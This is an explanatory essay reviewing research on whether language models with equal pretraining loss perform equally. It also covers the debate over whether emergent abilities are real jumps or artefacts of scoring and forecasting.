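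Such a curve can mislead if the models differ only in size, because larger models usually have both lower losses and higher scores. Loss and scores will then correlate even if loss has nothing to do with ability, as shoe size and reading age do among schoolchildren. A more informative test compares models that reached the same loss in different ways, such as a small model trained on a lot of text and a large one trained on less.

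### Models trained on the same text

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models that allow this comparison. The models had between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and each learned from one of three collections of web text (C4, RedPajama or RefinedWeb). They were trained on between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. A ratio near 20 gives about the lowest loss for a given amount of computing power, but developers often go far beyond it, a practice called over-training, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, for example, had a ratio of 290.

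Among models trained on the same collection, the average error rate on 17 tasks followed roughly one curve, whatever combination of size and text had produced the loss:

Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here L is the loss on held-out C4 text, ε is the error rate at very high loss, and k and γ are fitted constants. The curve gets steeper as the loss falls. If γ were 1, cutting the loss by 0.01 nats would remove 2.7 times as much error at a loss of 2 as at a loss of 3. This partly offsets the diminishing returns in the scaling laws. The formula reduces to 1 − e^(−ℓL), the chance of missing one exact answer of ℓ tokens, when ε and k are 1 and γ is ℓ.

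Gadre and colleagues used the curve to forecast how the 6.9-billion-parameter models would perform, based on runs that took a twentieth of the computing power. The forecast of average error was off by 0.05% of its true value for RedPajama, 0.14% for C4 and 2.9% for RefinedWeb. Individual tasks were much harder to forecast. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the forecast for the C4 model was off by 80%. Forecasts that were too high and too low presumably cancelled out in the average.

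The strong results also depended on the choice of tasks and models. The 17 tasks came from a list of 46, and at least one model with 154 million parameters had to beat chance by 10 percentage points on each. Leaving one 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit raised the prediction error for RedPajama from 0.05% to 10.6%.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for the features of training that move a model onto a different curve. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Instead of accuracy, they measured the loss on the correct answers to standard test questions. It followed the loss on ordinary text according to

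L_test ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where each E is an irreducible loss, and K and κ are fitted constants. The number of parameters made almost no difference to this curve, and neither did the optimisation settings or the amount of text a model could take in at once. Different tokenizers shifted it slightly. Even a switch from transformers to Mamba, a design that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token, changed little.

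Changing the training text, however, shifted the curve substantially. The models below each have about 420 million parameters and had trained on about 8 billion tokens. The validation losses are averaged over five text collections, and the test losses over five tests.

| Model | Training text | Validation loss | Loss on correct answers | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
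| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| Llama | The Pile | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 3.23 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same validation loss, 3.58, but their loss on correct answers was 4.04 for FineWeb-Edu and 4.78 for C4. Most of that gap comes from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, which makes sense because FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for their educational value. On HellaSwag, the C4 models were slightly ahead. The models trained on The Pile predicted ordinary text best but did much worse on the tests than the FineWeb-Edu models.

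This is strong evidence that, with the training text fixed, models with equal loss assign about the same probability to correct answers. But it doesn't quite show that they get the same number of questions right, because a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. On a set of hard science questions, the Mamba models' loss on correct answers fell along the expected curve, but their accuracy never rose above chance.

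Some evidence suggests that the training method can also matter. One published group of Llama models lay noticeably off the curve, perhaps because they use weight tying, in which the same parameters represent input tokens and predict output tokens. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adding layers in stages, starting from a smaller model, changed the relationship between perplexity and accuracy.

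*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) compared models that reached a given loss in even more varied ways. The models had 14 million to 600 million parameters and trained on parts of one collection, Dolma-3. Some trained on each passage once, some on the same passages up to 64 times, and others on the original passages plus paraphrases written by another language model. When performance was plotted against loss, all three groups fell on one curve, both for average accuracy on five tasks and for loss on the correct answers to harder tests.

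Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss predicts ability whatever the training setting. Their experiment doesn't support so broad a claim, because the models were small and all the text, including the paraphrases, came from Dolma-3. Still, they found that a model trained many times on a small dataset can perform as well as one trained once on a large dataset if their losses are equal.

### Public models trained on different text

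Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, found that loss and ability were closely related across 31 public base models from different companies, even though the models differed in training data, size, tokenizer and design. They measured each model's loss in bits per character, which is also the number of bits per character the model would need to compress the text. They used three collections of recent text, each matched to a kind of ability: web pages for knowledge and common sense, GitHub code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning.

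The average score on 12 standard benchmarks fell almost in a straight line as loss, measured in bits per character, rose. The correlation was −0.93, and a model's score typically differed from the line by 3.1 percentage points. If those differences are independent, two models with the same loss would typically score about 4 points apart. This gap is small compared with the range of scores across all the models, but large enough to reverse the order of two similar models.

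The link between loss and test scores was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. This probably explains most of the apparent conflict with Mayilvahanan and colleagues. A model trained on a lot of code usually does well on programming tests, and it also has a low loss on new code. Loss on text that resembles the task therefore reflects much of the effect of the training data, while average loss on general text does not.

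A developer can also raise a score without a matching fall in loss by training on the benchmark itself. Alibaba's three Qwen models scored above the line in mathematics, and they gave suspiciously high probabilities to the questions in two of the tests, which suggests they had been trained on those questions. Huang and colleagues left these models out of the mathematics fit. DeepSeek's coding models were also above the line, and Huang and colleagues suspected they had been trained on private data resembling the tests, but couldn't check.

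### Tasks where the curve breaks down

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the models of Gadre and colleagues on all 46 tasks, one at a time. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

The 39% measures how often a simple formula fits, not how often equal loss means equal performance. On some tasks, a score may stay at chance until the loss falls below a threshold and then rise quickly, as Du and colleagues have reported. A formula fitted to the weaker models would miss the rise, but two models with the same loss could still have the same score. They could also have the same score on a task where scores get steadily worse as loss improves, although lower loss would hardly indicate greater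 ability there. The widely scattered scores are more direct evidence against a tight link between loss and performance.

Many of the 46 tasks were also too hard for these models. Gadre and colleagues had left out 29 of them because even the best of their 154-million-parameter models scored less than 10 points above chance, and scores that close to chance are of little use for measuring the effect of loss. But difficulty doesn't explain every irregular case. Scores on Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed direction even though the task passed their filter.

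The choice of validation text also affected which models looked better at a given loss. When loss was measured on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama performed equally well on HellaSwag at equal loss. When loss was measured on a collection of computer code, the C4 models seemed much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better at equal loss on C4, while the C4 models looked better at equal loss on code.

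The task scores were the same in both plots. C4 is filtered for ordinary English, while RedPajama includes code, so a model trained on C4 has a high loss on code, which has little to do with how well it reads a conversation. Plotting its task scores against that loss makes them look surprisingly good. A claim that one model performs better than another at the same loss is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the text used to measure the loss.

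Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared ten tasks that appear in two research projects and highlighted three whose curves differed between them. On Commonsense QA, the curve changed direction in one project but followed a clean trend in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend seemed to vanish in one project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the unreliability therefore comes from how researchers test models, which they can fix, but it also means a curve from one laboratory may not hold in another.

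Lourie's later work is more favourable to loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues accept that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities if their pretraining data are the same, and call this the "perplexity-capability correspondence". They still think many of those capabilities are impossible to know in advance. The two views are compatible because two models can be equally good at something nobody predicted either could do. However, the correspondence relies heavily on experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which mostly measured the probability of correct answers rather than how often models answered correctly.

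### Equal loss before fine-tuning, unequal ability after it

So far the tests have mostly used base models. Developers usually then fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. It is less clear that loss predicts how well a model will do after fine-tuning.

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that models with the same pretraining loss can differ in how well they transfer to other tasks. Continuing to train a model after its loss had stopped falling still improved its performance on those tasks. Ordinary training gave better results than an adversarial method that reached the same loss, and larger models did better than smaller ones at equal loss. The proposed explanation is that many parameter settings give the same loss, and training is more likely to reach some of them than others.

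Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that size hardly mattered, whereas the 2022 experiments found an advantage for larger models. Both results could be right, because the differences in the 2022 experiments were clearest where loss was close to its minimum. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained their own models on at most about 20 tokens per parameter, far from that point, and tested them without fine-tuning.

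*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that, past some point, longer pretraining makes a base model less adaptable. It calls this "catastrophic overtraining" and finds it in several existing models of different sizes and designs. A theoretical analysis suggests that the effect is worst when the fine-tuning task is unlike the pretraining task. In that case it may be inevitable, even if the developer limits how far fine-tuning can change the model. It remains unclear which features of pretraining affect its severity.

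Longer pretraining normally lowers the loss, but the model with the lower loss can still be the weaker one after fine-tuning. Gadre and colleagues found that over-trained base models stayed on the same curve relating loss to task performance as other models, but they didn't fine-tune them, so they left open how much over-training helps after fine-tuning. According to the work on coverage, average loss is also a poor measure of whether a model gives good answers enough probability for later training to find them.

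A falling loss does not always bring better results. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models on molecules written as strings of symbols and tested them on 36 tasks of predicting chemical properties. As training continued, the loss kept falling, even on the molecules used in the tests, but the results after fine-tuning soon levelled off. When Sagawa and Kojima froze the network and trained only a simple predictor on top of it, results on 26 of the 36 tasks tended to get worse as the loss fell. These models fill in missing symbols instead of predicting the next one, and they were trained on molecules rather than prose, so the study provides little evidence about how often this happens in GPT models.

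A small experiment with GPT-2 addresses the question more directly. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (2026), the blogger Giles Thomas compared 14 models he had trained in the style of the smallest GPT-2 with two of OpenAI's original GPT-2 models. He measured each model's loss on web text, fine-tuned it on a set of instructions and answers, and had GPT-5.5 mark its answers to new instructions out of 100.

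| Model | Loss on web text | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 medium | 3.23 | 41.6 |
| Thomas's model with the lowest loss | 3.42 | 19.3 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 3.50 | 26.7 |
| Thomas's model with the highest score | 3.67 | 20.7 |
| Thomas's model with the highest loss | 4.17 | 18.7 |

Three of Thomas's models had a lower loss than GPT-2 small, but none matched its score. Among his own 14 models, the rank correlation between lower loss and higher score is about zero. Without the two he trained on FineWeb-Edu, it is still only about 0.2, which could easily be chance with so few models.

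Several differences could explain why OpenAI's model did better. It was trained on different text, drawn from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and probably had much more training. Thomas also measured the loss on text from the same source as most of his own training data, which should favour his models. His models have 163 million parameters, while GPT-2 small has 124 million because it uses weight tying. He stopped fine-tuning each model when its loss on held-out examples began to rise, which took two passes through the examples for OpenAI's models and three to seven for his. The scores of his own models are also noisy, as their order changed when he repeated the test. But GPT-2 small had a consistent advantage, so noise in the marking doesn't fully explain it.

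### Predicting scores directly from computing power

Loss may not be necessary for predicting task scores at all. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to the computing power used in training. For models with the same number of training tokens per parameter, they proposed

−ln Q = A / C^α

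where C is the computing power, A and α are constants fitted to each task, and Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. Suppose that ten times the computing power halves the left-hand side. A model that starts at 1% will reach 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87% with successive tenfold increases. The score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, although the formula has no break anywhere.

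In 130 runs, Krajewski and colleagues trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, then tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the formula to the runs that used less computing power and predicted the scores of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

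They also compared the direct formula with the usual method, which predicts loss from computing power and then accuracy from loss. The direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the usual method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger misses to errors accumulating over two steps. If they are right, some of the poor forecasts in earlier work came from the forecasting method, and the underlying scores were more regular than they seemed.

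This is a good but partial answer to the claim that task scores are too erratic to predict. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data mixture fixed, and their main fits excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. They say that prediction becomes reliable only above a level of computing power that varies by task. When they trained on C4 alone, the models stayed at chance on code and mathematics. They used 12 popular benchmarks, so their success doesn't show that the 28 irregular tasks would have become regular with larger models. A developer trying to predict when a new ability will first appear still has no above-chance scores to fit.

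In the experiments behind the direct formula, accuracy also closely followed several measures of loss, so the formula does not show that loss is unrelated to ability. When the data and the number of tokens per parameter are fixed, computing power determines both loss and accuracy fairly well, so either one can be used to predict the other. The runs by Gadre and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues provide better evidence that loss carries information of its own, because their models reached similar losses with very different amounts of computing power.

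### Why the GPT generations don't share one curve

For base models trained on the same text, loss on a fixed validation set predicts average performance well across tasks they have begun to be able to do, but it is less reliable for any single task. If developers then fine-tune the models, the comparison holds only if they fine-tune them all the same way. The work on over-training suggests that even then, models with equal loss may not perform equally.

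GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 don't meet these conditions. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on different text, GPT-4's training mixture is secret, and only GPT-4 went through post-training. Their published losses were also measured on different texts. A difference in score between two generations could therefore come from lower loss, from training text better suited to the test, or from post-training, and we can't separate these causes using the published losses.

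The training text alone could have a large effect. In experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, changing the text cut the loss on MMLU answers from 5.33 to 2.24 at the same validation loss. The change from GPT-2's text to GPT-3's may not have had a similar effect, and it may not have helped on every test.

The eight models OpenAI trained for GPT-3 allow a much cleaner comparison, because they were trained on the same mixture of text and had no post-training. One has 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Comparing it with GPT-2 gives a rough idea of how much the new text and longer training improved performance at nearly the same size. Comparing it with the 175-billion-parameter model shows how performance changed with greater size and lower loss.

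## Benchmark curves and the dispute over sudden jumps

One of the best-known examples of an ability that seems to appear suddenly comes from the eight models OpenAI trained for GPT-3. On sums of two three-digit numbers, the model with about 6 billion parameters got 1% right, the one with 13 billion got 8%, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, got 80%. The average loss fell smoothly across the same models. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) quote these scores in their survey of research on such gains, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Researchers disagree about whether the gains are sudden changes in what models can do or a product of how people score them.

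### Flat curves that suddenly rise

BIG-bench, with more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers, let people look for the same pattern more widely. Its creators gave each task a "breakthroughness" rating, which is high when scores leap at some model size. According to Berti and colleagues, the highly rated tasks included spotting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and doing arithmetic with modified rules. The creators also noticed that the leaps disappeared when scoring gave partial credit, which later became the main argument against sudden jumps.

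*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the pattern its usual name, calling an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In practice, scores stay near chance up to a certain scale and then rise well above chance, so extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted the rise. The table shows where this happened on two of the paper's tests. One is a BIG-bench set of additions, subtractions and multiplications, on which models without the ability score about zero. The other is MMLU, whose exam questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%.

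| Test | Model family | Largest model near chance | Next model, clearly above chance | Increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 1.9 times |
| Arithmetic | LaMDA (Google) | 29 billion | 68 billion | 5 times |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43 times |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 66 times |

The last column shows a weakness in the MMLU evidence for sudden jumps. Gopher and Chinchilla scored about 60% and 68%, far above the 7-billion-parameter models in their families, but neither family had a model in between. Gradual improvement would fit those points as well as a sudden jump would. The arithmetic curves are better evidence because the neighbouring models are much closer in size.

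Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They judged 67 to be emergent, 25 of them with LaMDA or GPT-3 and 42 only with PaLM, a later Google model of up to 540 billion parameters. Scores improved smoothly on 58 tasks and stayed at chance for every model on 45, while the other 40 fit none of these patterns. The sorting involved judgement. For example, they listed the chemical elements task as smooth, although BIG-bench's creators had rated it as a strong breakthrough. No kind of task stood out as especially prone to jumps, and arithmetic, where people had first noticed the pattern, had a fairly low share of emergent tasks.

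When an ability appeared depended on more than model size. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model did not, although both were larger and had used more computing power. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training text may be part of the reason. This fits the controlled experiments in which changing the text moved models onto a different curve.

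Wei and colleagues also examined whether the scoring caused the jumps. On six tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped, the loss on the correct answers was already falling among small models whose scores hadn't moved, so the scores didn't capture some of the improvement. But on the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss also began to fall faster at about the model size where the scores jumped. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the probabilities that the models gave to right and wrong answers at first rose together, and scores rose only once those probabilities diverged. When they rescored several written tasks with measures that give partial credit, the jumps remained. They concluded that the choice of scoring was at best an incomplete explanation.

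### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a cliff

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that scoring explains much more than that. The argument starts from a family of models whose loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly with size. Suppose each step up in size halves this loss, and the answer is a five-digit number with one token per digit. The probability of getting a digit right is e raised to minus the loss. If errors are independent, the probability of getting all five right is the fifth power of that.

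| Model | Loss per digit (nats) | Each digit right | Average wrong digits | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

Counting wrong digits shows steady progress from the start, while counting only perfect answers shows almost no success from the first two models. On a test of 100 questions, the first would almost certainly score zero and the second would get about two right. If a laboratory had trained only models 1, 2 and 5, its chart would show 0%, 2% and 61%, and readers would probably call the jump a breakthrough. So an apparent jump can come from the scoring rule, from having too few questions to tell a small score from zero, and from gaps between the larger models.

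Multiple-choice scoring is abrupt in another way. With two options, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 49% scores zero, while one that gives it 51% gets full marks. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

GPT-3's addition scores rose from 1% to 8% to 80% as the models grew, but these scores can fit a smooth curve whose points are far apart. Krajewski and colleagues proposed the formula −ln Q = A/C^α, in which accuracy Q rises smoothly with computing power C. Fitting it to the two smaller models alone, with the compute figures that Wei and colleagues list, gives a forecast of 79% for the 175-billion-parameter model, which scored 80%. The close agreement is partly luck, because the score reported as 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which moves the forecast from 88%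 to 72%. The forecast is also retrospective, since nobody had this formula in 2020.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models that outsiders could then query, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped suddenly as the models got larger. On the same answers, the token edit distance, which is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the output, fell gradually. On a larger set of test questions, even the small models' accuracy was above chance.

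Berti and colleagues found this evidence less convincing than it looks. Some of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and the accuracy curves in the larger test look smooth partly because they are plotted on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest. Berti and colleagues also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability. In their example, a model that adds 4,237 and 5,487 and gets 2,724 instead of 9,724 is wrong by only one token but off by 7,000. The experiment had no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so no metric could show what happens across the range where accuracy rose most.

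For BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues relied mostly on published scores. A numerical indicator of emergence flagged at most 5 of the 39 metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact match. The 92% would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of all results used those two metrics, since popular metrics would lead such a list in any case. Berti and colleagues object to the indicator's cutoff of 100. The indicator divides the full range of scores by the typical change from one model to the next, so scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

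In a third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in networks that process images, where they knew of no reports of abrupt gains. Among networks trained to compress and rebuild small photographs, larger ones made steadily smaller errors. When the researchers counted only the images rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as network size increased. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if every character in a set was classified correctly.

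This shows that a scoring rule can produce a jump where the underlying performance has none. It can't show that every jump in language models has this cause. Schaeffer and his co-authors claim only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, not that language models cannot have them. In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer went further, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought the work didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence.

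### Thresholds that remain under other metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, proposed studying emergent abilities in terms of loss rather than model size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Three of these, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, and the researchers tested them about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 had up to 6 billion parameters and were trained separately on up to 500 billion tokens. On 12 tests, models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

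On eight of the tests, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 nats and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and Chinese. None of the 28 smaller runs scored clearly above chance on these four, as expected if their losses stayed above the threshold. The 2.2 figure applies only to this experiment because it depends on the text and tokenizer.

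Scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar lettered multiple-choice format, improved from the start, which suggests that the delay on MMLU was not just a matter of learning the format. Du and colleagues think the difference is due to difficulty, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge that the model must have picked up in training.

To answer the objection that the scoring method creates the effect, Du and colleagues repeated the MMLU and C-Eval tests with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability of the correct option stayed at the level of guessing, then began to rise near the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this early improvement has nothing to do with the subject matter. On a four-option test, a model that always puts all its probability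 on option A has a Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better, and one that always spreads its probability evenly has a score of 0.75. Neither score requires any knowledge of the subject. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less overconfident, and only scores below 0.75 indicate knowledge.

They applied the same reasoning to four BIG-bench tasks on which the earlier paper had found that LaMDA's jumps vanished under the Brier score. If the scores were averaged over the options, as seems likely, guessing would give 0.25 on the tasks with two options, 0.19 with four and 0.16 with five. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, so even the smooth curves show an ability that the smaller models lacked.

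This is a good reply, but Du and colleagues found a late start followed by gradual improvement, not a sudden jump. Their formula sets performance to zero while loss is above the threshold and lets it increase steadily as loss falls below it. They also applied the continuous metrics only to the two exam tests. All-or-nothing scoring is a more obvious explanation for the results on the mathematics problems, where a model has to get a chain of steps right.

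There is also evidence of sharp changes in what a network learns. In an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), described by Berti and colleagues, models trained on a large amount of web text mixed with a small share of invented biographies. Below a critical share, a model memorised almost nothing from the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. A similar threshold appeared in model size. Both thresholds were visible in the loss itself, without any exam-style scoring. The proposed explanation is that a network has limited capacity, and training uses it where it lowers the loss most. As long as learning common web text lowers the loss more, no capacity goes to the biographies. In this case, a smooth overall loss could hide an abrupt change in what the model learns, as the quantization model suggests, although invented biographies are much tidier than most of the knowledge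 people ask models for.

By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks, according to Berti and colleagues. They analysed 1,186 public models on six of the benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. The curves were continuous, though some rose and fell in waves. But the models came from many developers and differed in their training text and methods. If each family had a sharp threshold at its own size, the pooled curve would still look gradual.

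### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Laboratories usually train one model at each large size because each run is expensive. Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose experiments Berti and colleagues summarise, asked what would happen if someone trained many with different random seeds. The seed sets a network's starting values and often the order of its training data. One would expect models that differ only in their seed to perform about equally well.

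Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 transformers at each size on two small artificial tasks: counting, and adding numbers written in reverse. Near the size where performance starts to rise quickly, the runs split into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that hadn't. As size increased, the share of successful runs and their average score rose smoothly, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success.

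A made-up example shows how this affects a published curve. Suppose successful runs score 80% and failed runs 5%, and that the chance of success at four successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average over many runs would be about 13%, 28%, 50% and 73%. A laboratory that trains one model per size would quite likely get 5%, 5%, 80% and 80%. Each of its models really has or lacks the ability, but the size at which the curve jumps depends partly on chance.

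Training hundreds of full-sized language models wasn't feasible, so for natural language Zhao and colleagues took two small Qwen models, reset their final layers and trained each further with 80 random seeds on news text mixed with exam questions. The losses on MMLU again formed more than one cluster, which a statistical test showed was unlikely to be chance. Since loss is a continuous measure, all-or-nothing scoring can't be the cause. But resetting the last layers of a finished model is very different from training one from scratch, and no one knows how often runs of GPT-3's size would form clusters like these. This matters because GPT-3's addition scores come from a single run at each size.

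### When only the finished result counts

So far the dispute has been about which metric gives the true picture. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts much of the mirage argument but still thinks some sudden gains matter. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to near certainty over a short period. Both measurements are correct, but the second is the useful one for someone who has to clear the hurdle.

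Barak argues that many real tasks are like this, particularly those that involve reasoning, because a single wrong step can throw off everything that follows. A program that doesn't run or a proof with a false line deserves little or no partial credit. In Berti and colleagues' example, 2,724 has three of the four digits of 9,724 right, but that doesn't help someone adding up a bill. Partial credit is reasonable for other tasks, since a translation with one clumsy phrase is still useful, and so is a summary that leaves out a minor point.

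Edit distance and exact match therefore suit different purposes, and neither is neutral. Edit distance is better for detecting progress in small models, and exact match is better for deciding whether to trust a model with bookkeeping. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether people's judgements of a model have thresholds of this kind. If those judgements do, users could honestly report a sudden improvement in a model whose error rate had fallen steadily.

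### Why scores are hard to forecast even without a jump

Even a continuous metric often doesn't make abilities predictable on multiple-choice tests, according to Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They followed individual questions from 12 benchmarks through five families of models and measured how closely the result on each question tracked the computing power used in training.

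A multiple-choice score takes several steps to compute. The model gives each option a probability as a continuation of the text, out of everything it might have written. The tester then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The option with the largest share becomes the model's answer. Suppose a small model gives the four options these probabilities, and a larger one changes them as shown:

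| Option | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2% | 4% |
| Tempting wrong answer | 1% | 6% |
| Other two, each | 0.5% | 1% |
| Correct answer's share of the four | 50% | 33% |
| Score on the question | 1 | 0 |

The larger model assigns the correct answer twice the probability that the smaller one does, so its loss on that answer is 0.69 nats lower. It still gets the question wrong because the probability of the tempting wrong answer rose even more. Similar cases are bound to be common as models learn what people tend to write, since people also write plausible mistakes.

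On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of the questions. When the measure also took the wrong options into account, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Switching from that measure to the Brier score made little difference, but switching to accuracy weakened the link further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

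This qualifies the advice in the 2023 paper, written by three of the same authors, that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting. The Brier score is continuous, but it is still hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. A forecaster would have to predict those probabilities too, which Schaeffer and colleagues think may be possible. Erratic movements on single questions tend to cancel out in an average, which helps explain why averages are easier to forecast than single tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that only 39% of single tasks followed a smooth trend.

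Forecasting is hardest when every existing model scores at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a partial solution. Models fine-tuned on examples of a task start to beat chance at a smaller scale than models that are only prompted, and more examples lower that scale further. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to this shift, and used it to estimate the scale at which models would manage the task from a few examples in the prompt. On tests that included MMLU and GSM8K, the method could in some cases correctly predict whether models trained with up to four times the compute would beat chance. That gives a developer useful warning when planning the next run, but it is a small increase compared with the step from the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to the full model, which took nearly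 14 times the compute.

### What OpenAI could and couldn't foresee about GPT-4

OpenAI's published forecasts for GPT-4 are the best-known attempt to do this for a major release. They were accurate for the final loss and mostly accurate for the HumanEval programming problems. For HumanEval, OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts at a problem that succeed) rather than the number of problems GPT-4 would solve. It assumed that this average would approach zero as a power law in compute.

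This choice avoids much of what makes jumps appear. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and one that solves it once in a hundred will both almost always fail on a single try, but they are far apart on the logarithmic measure, and a trend can be fitted through them. The measure requires a model to succeed at least occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is infinite, which is why OpenAI left out the hardest problems. So the forecasts worked where smaller models already had a slight ability, as one would expect from the mirage argument.

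The same report includes a task on which following the trend would have given the wrong prediction. A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize had collected tasks on which bigger models did worse. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about a bet and has to say whether taking it was a good decision, given the odds. Good bets sometimes lose, and larger models had been more likely to judge a bet by its result. GPT-4 reversed the trend and got nearly every question right. All the earlier models had measurable scores that followed a clear trend, so neither a coarse metric nor a lack of data would have caused the wrong prediction.

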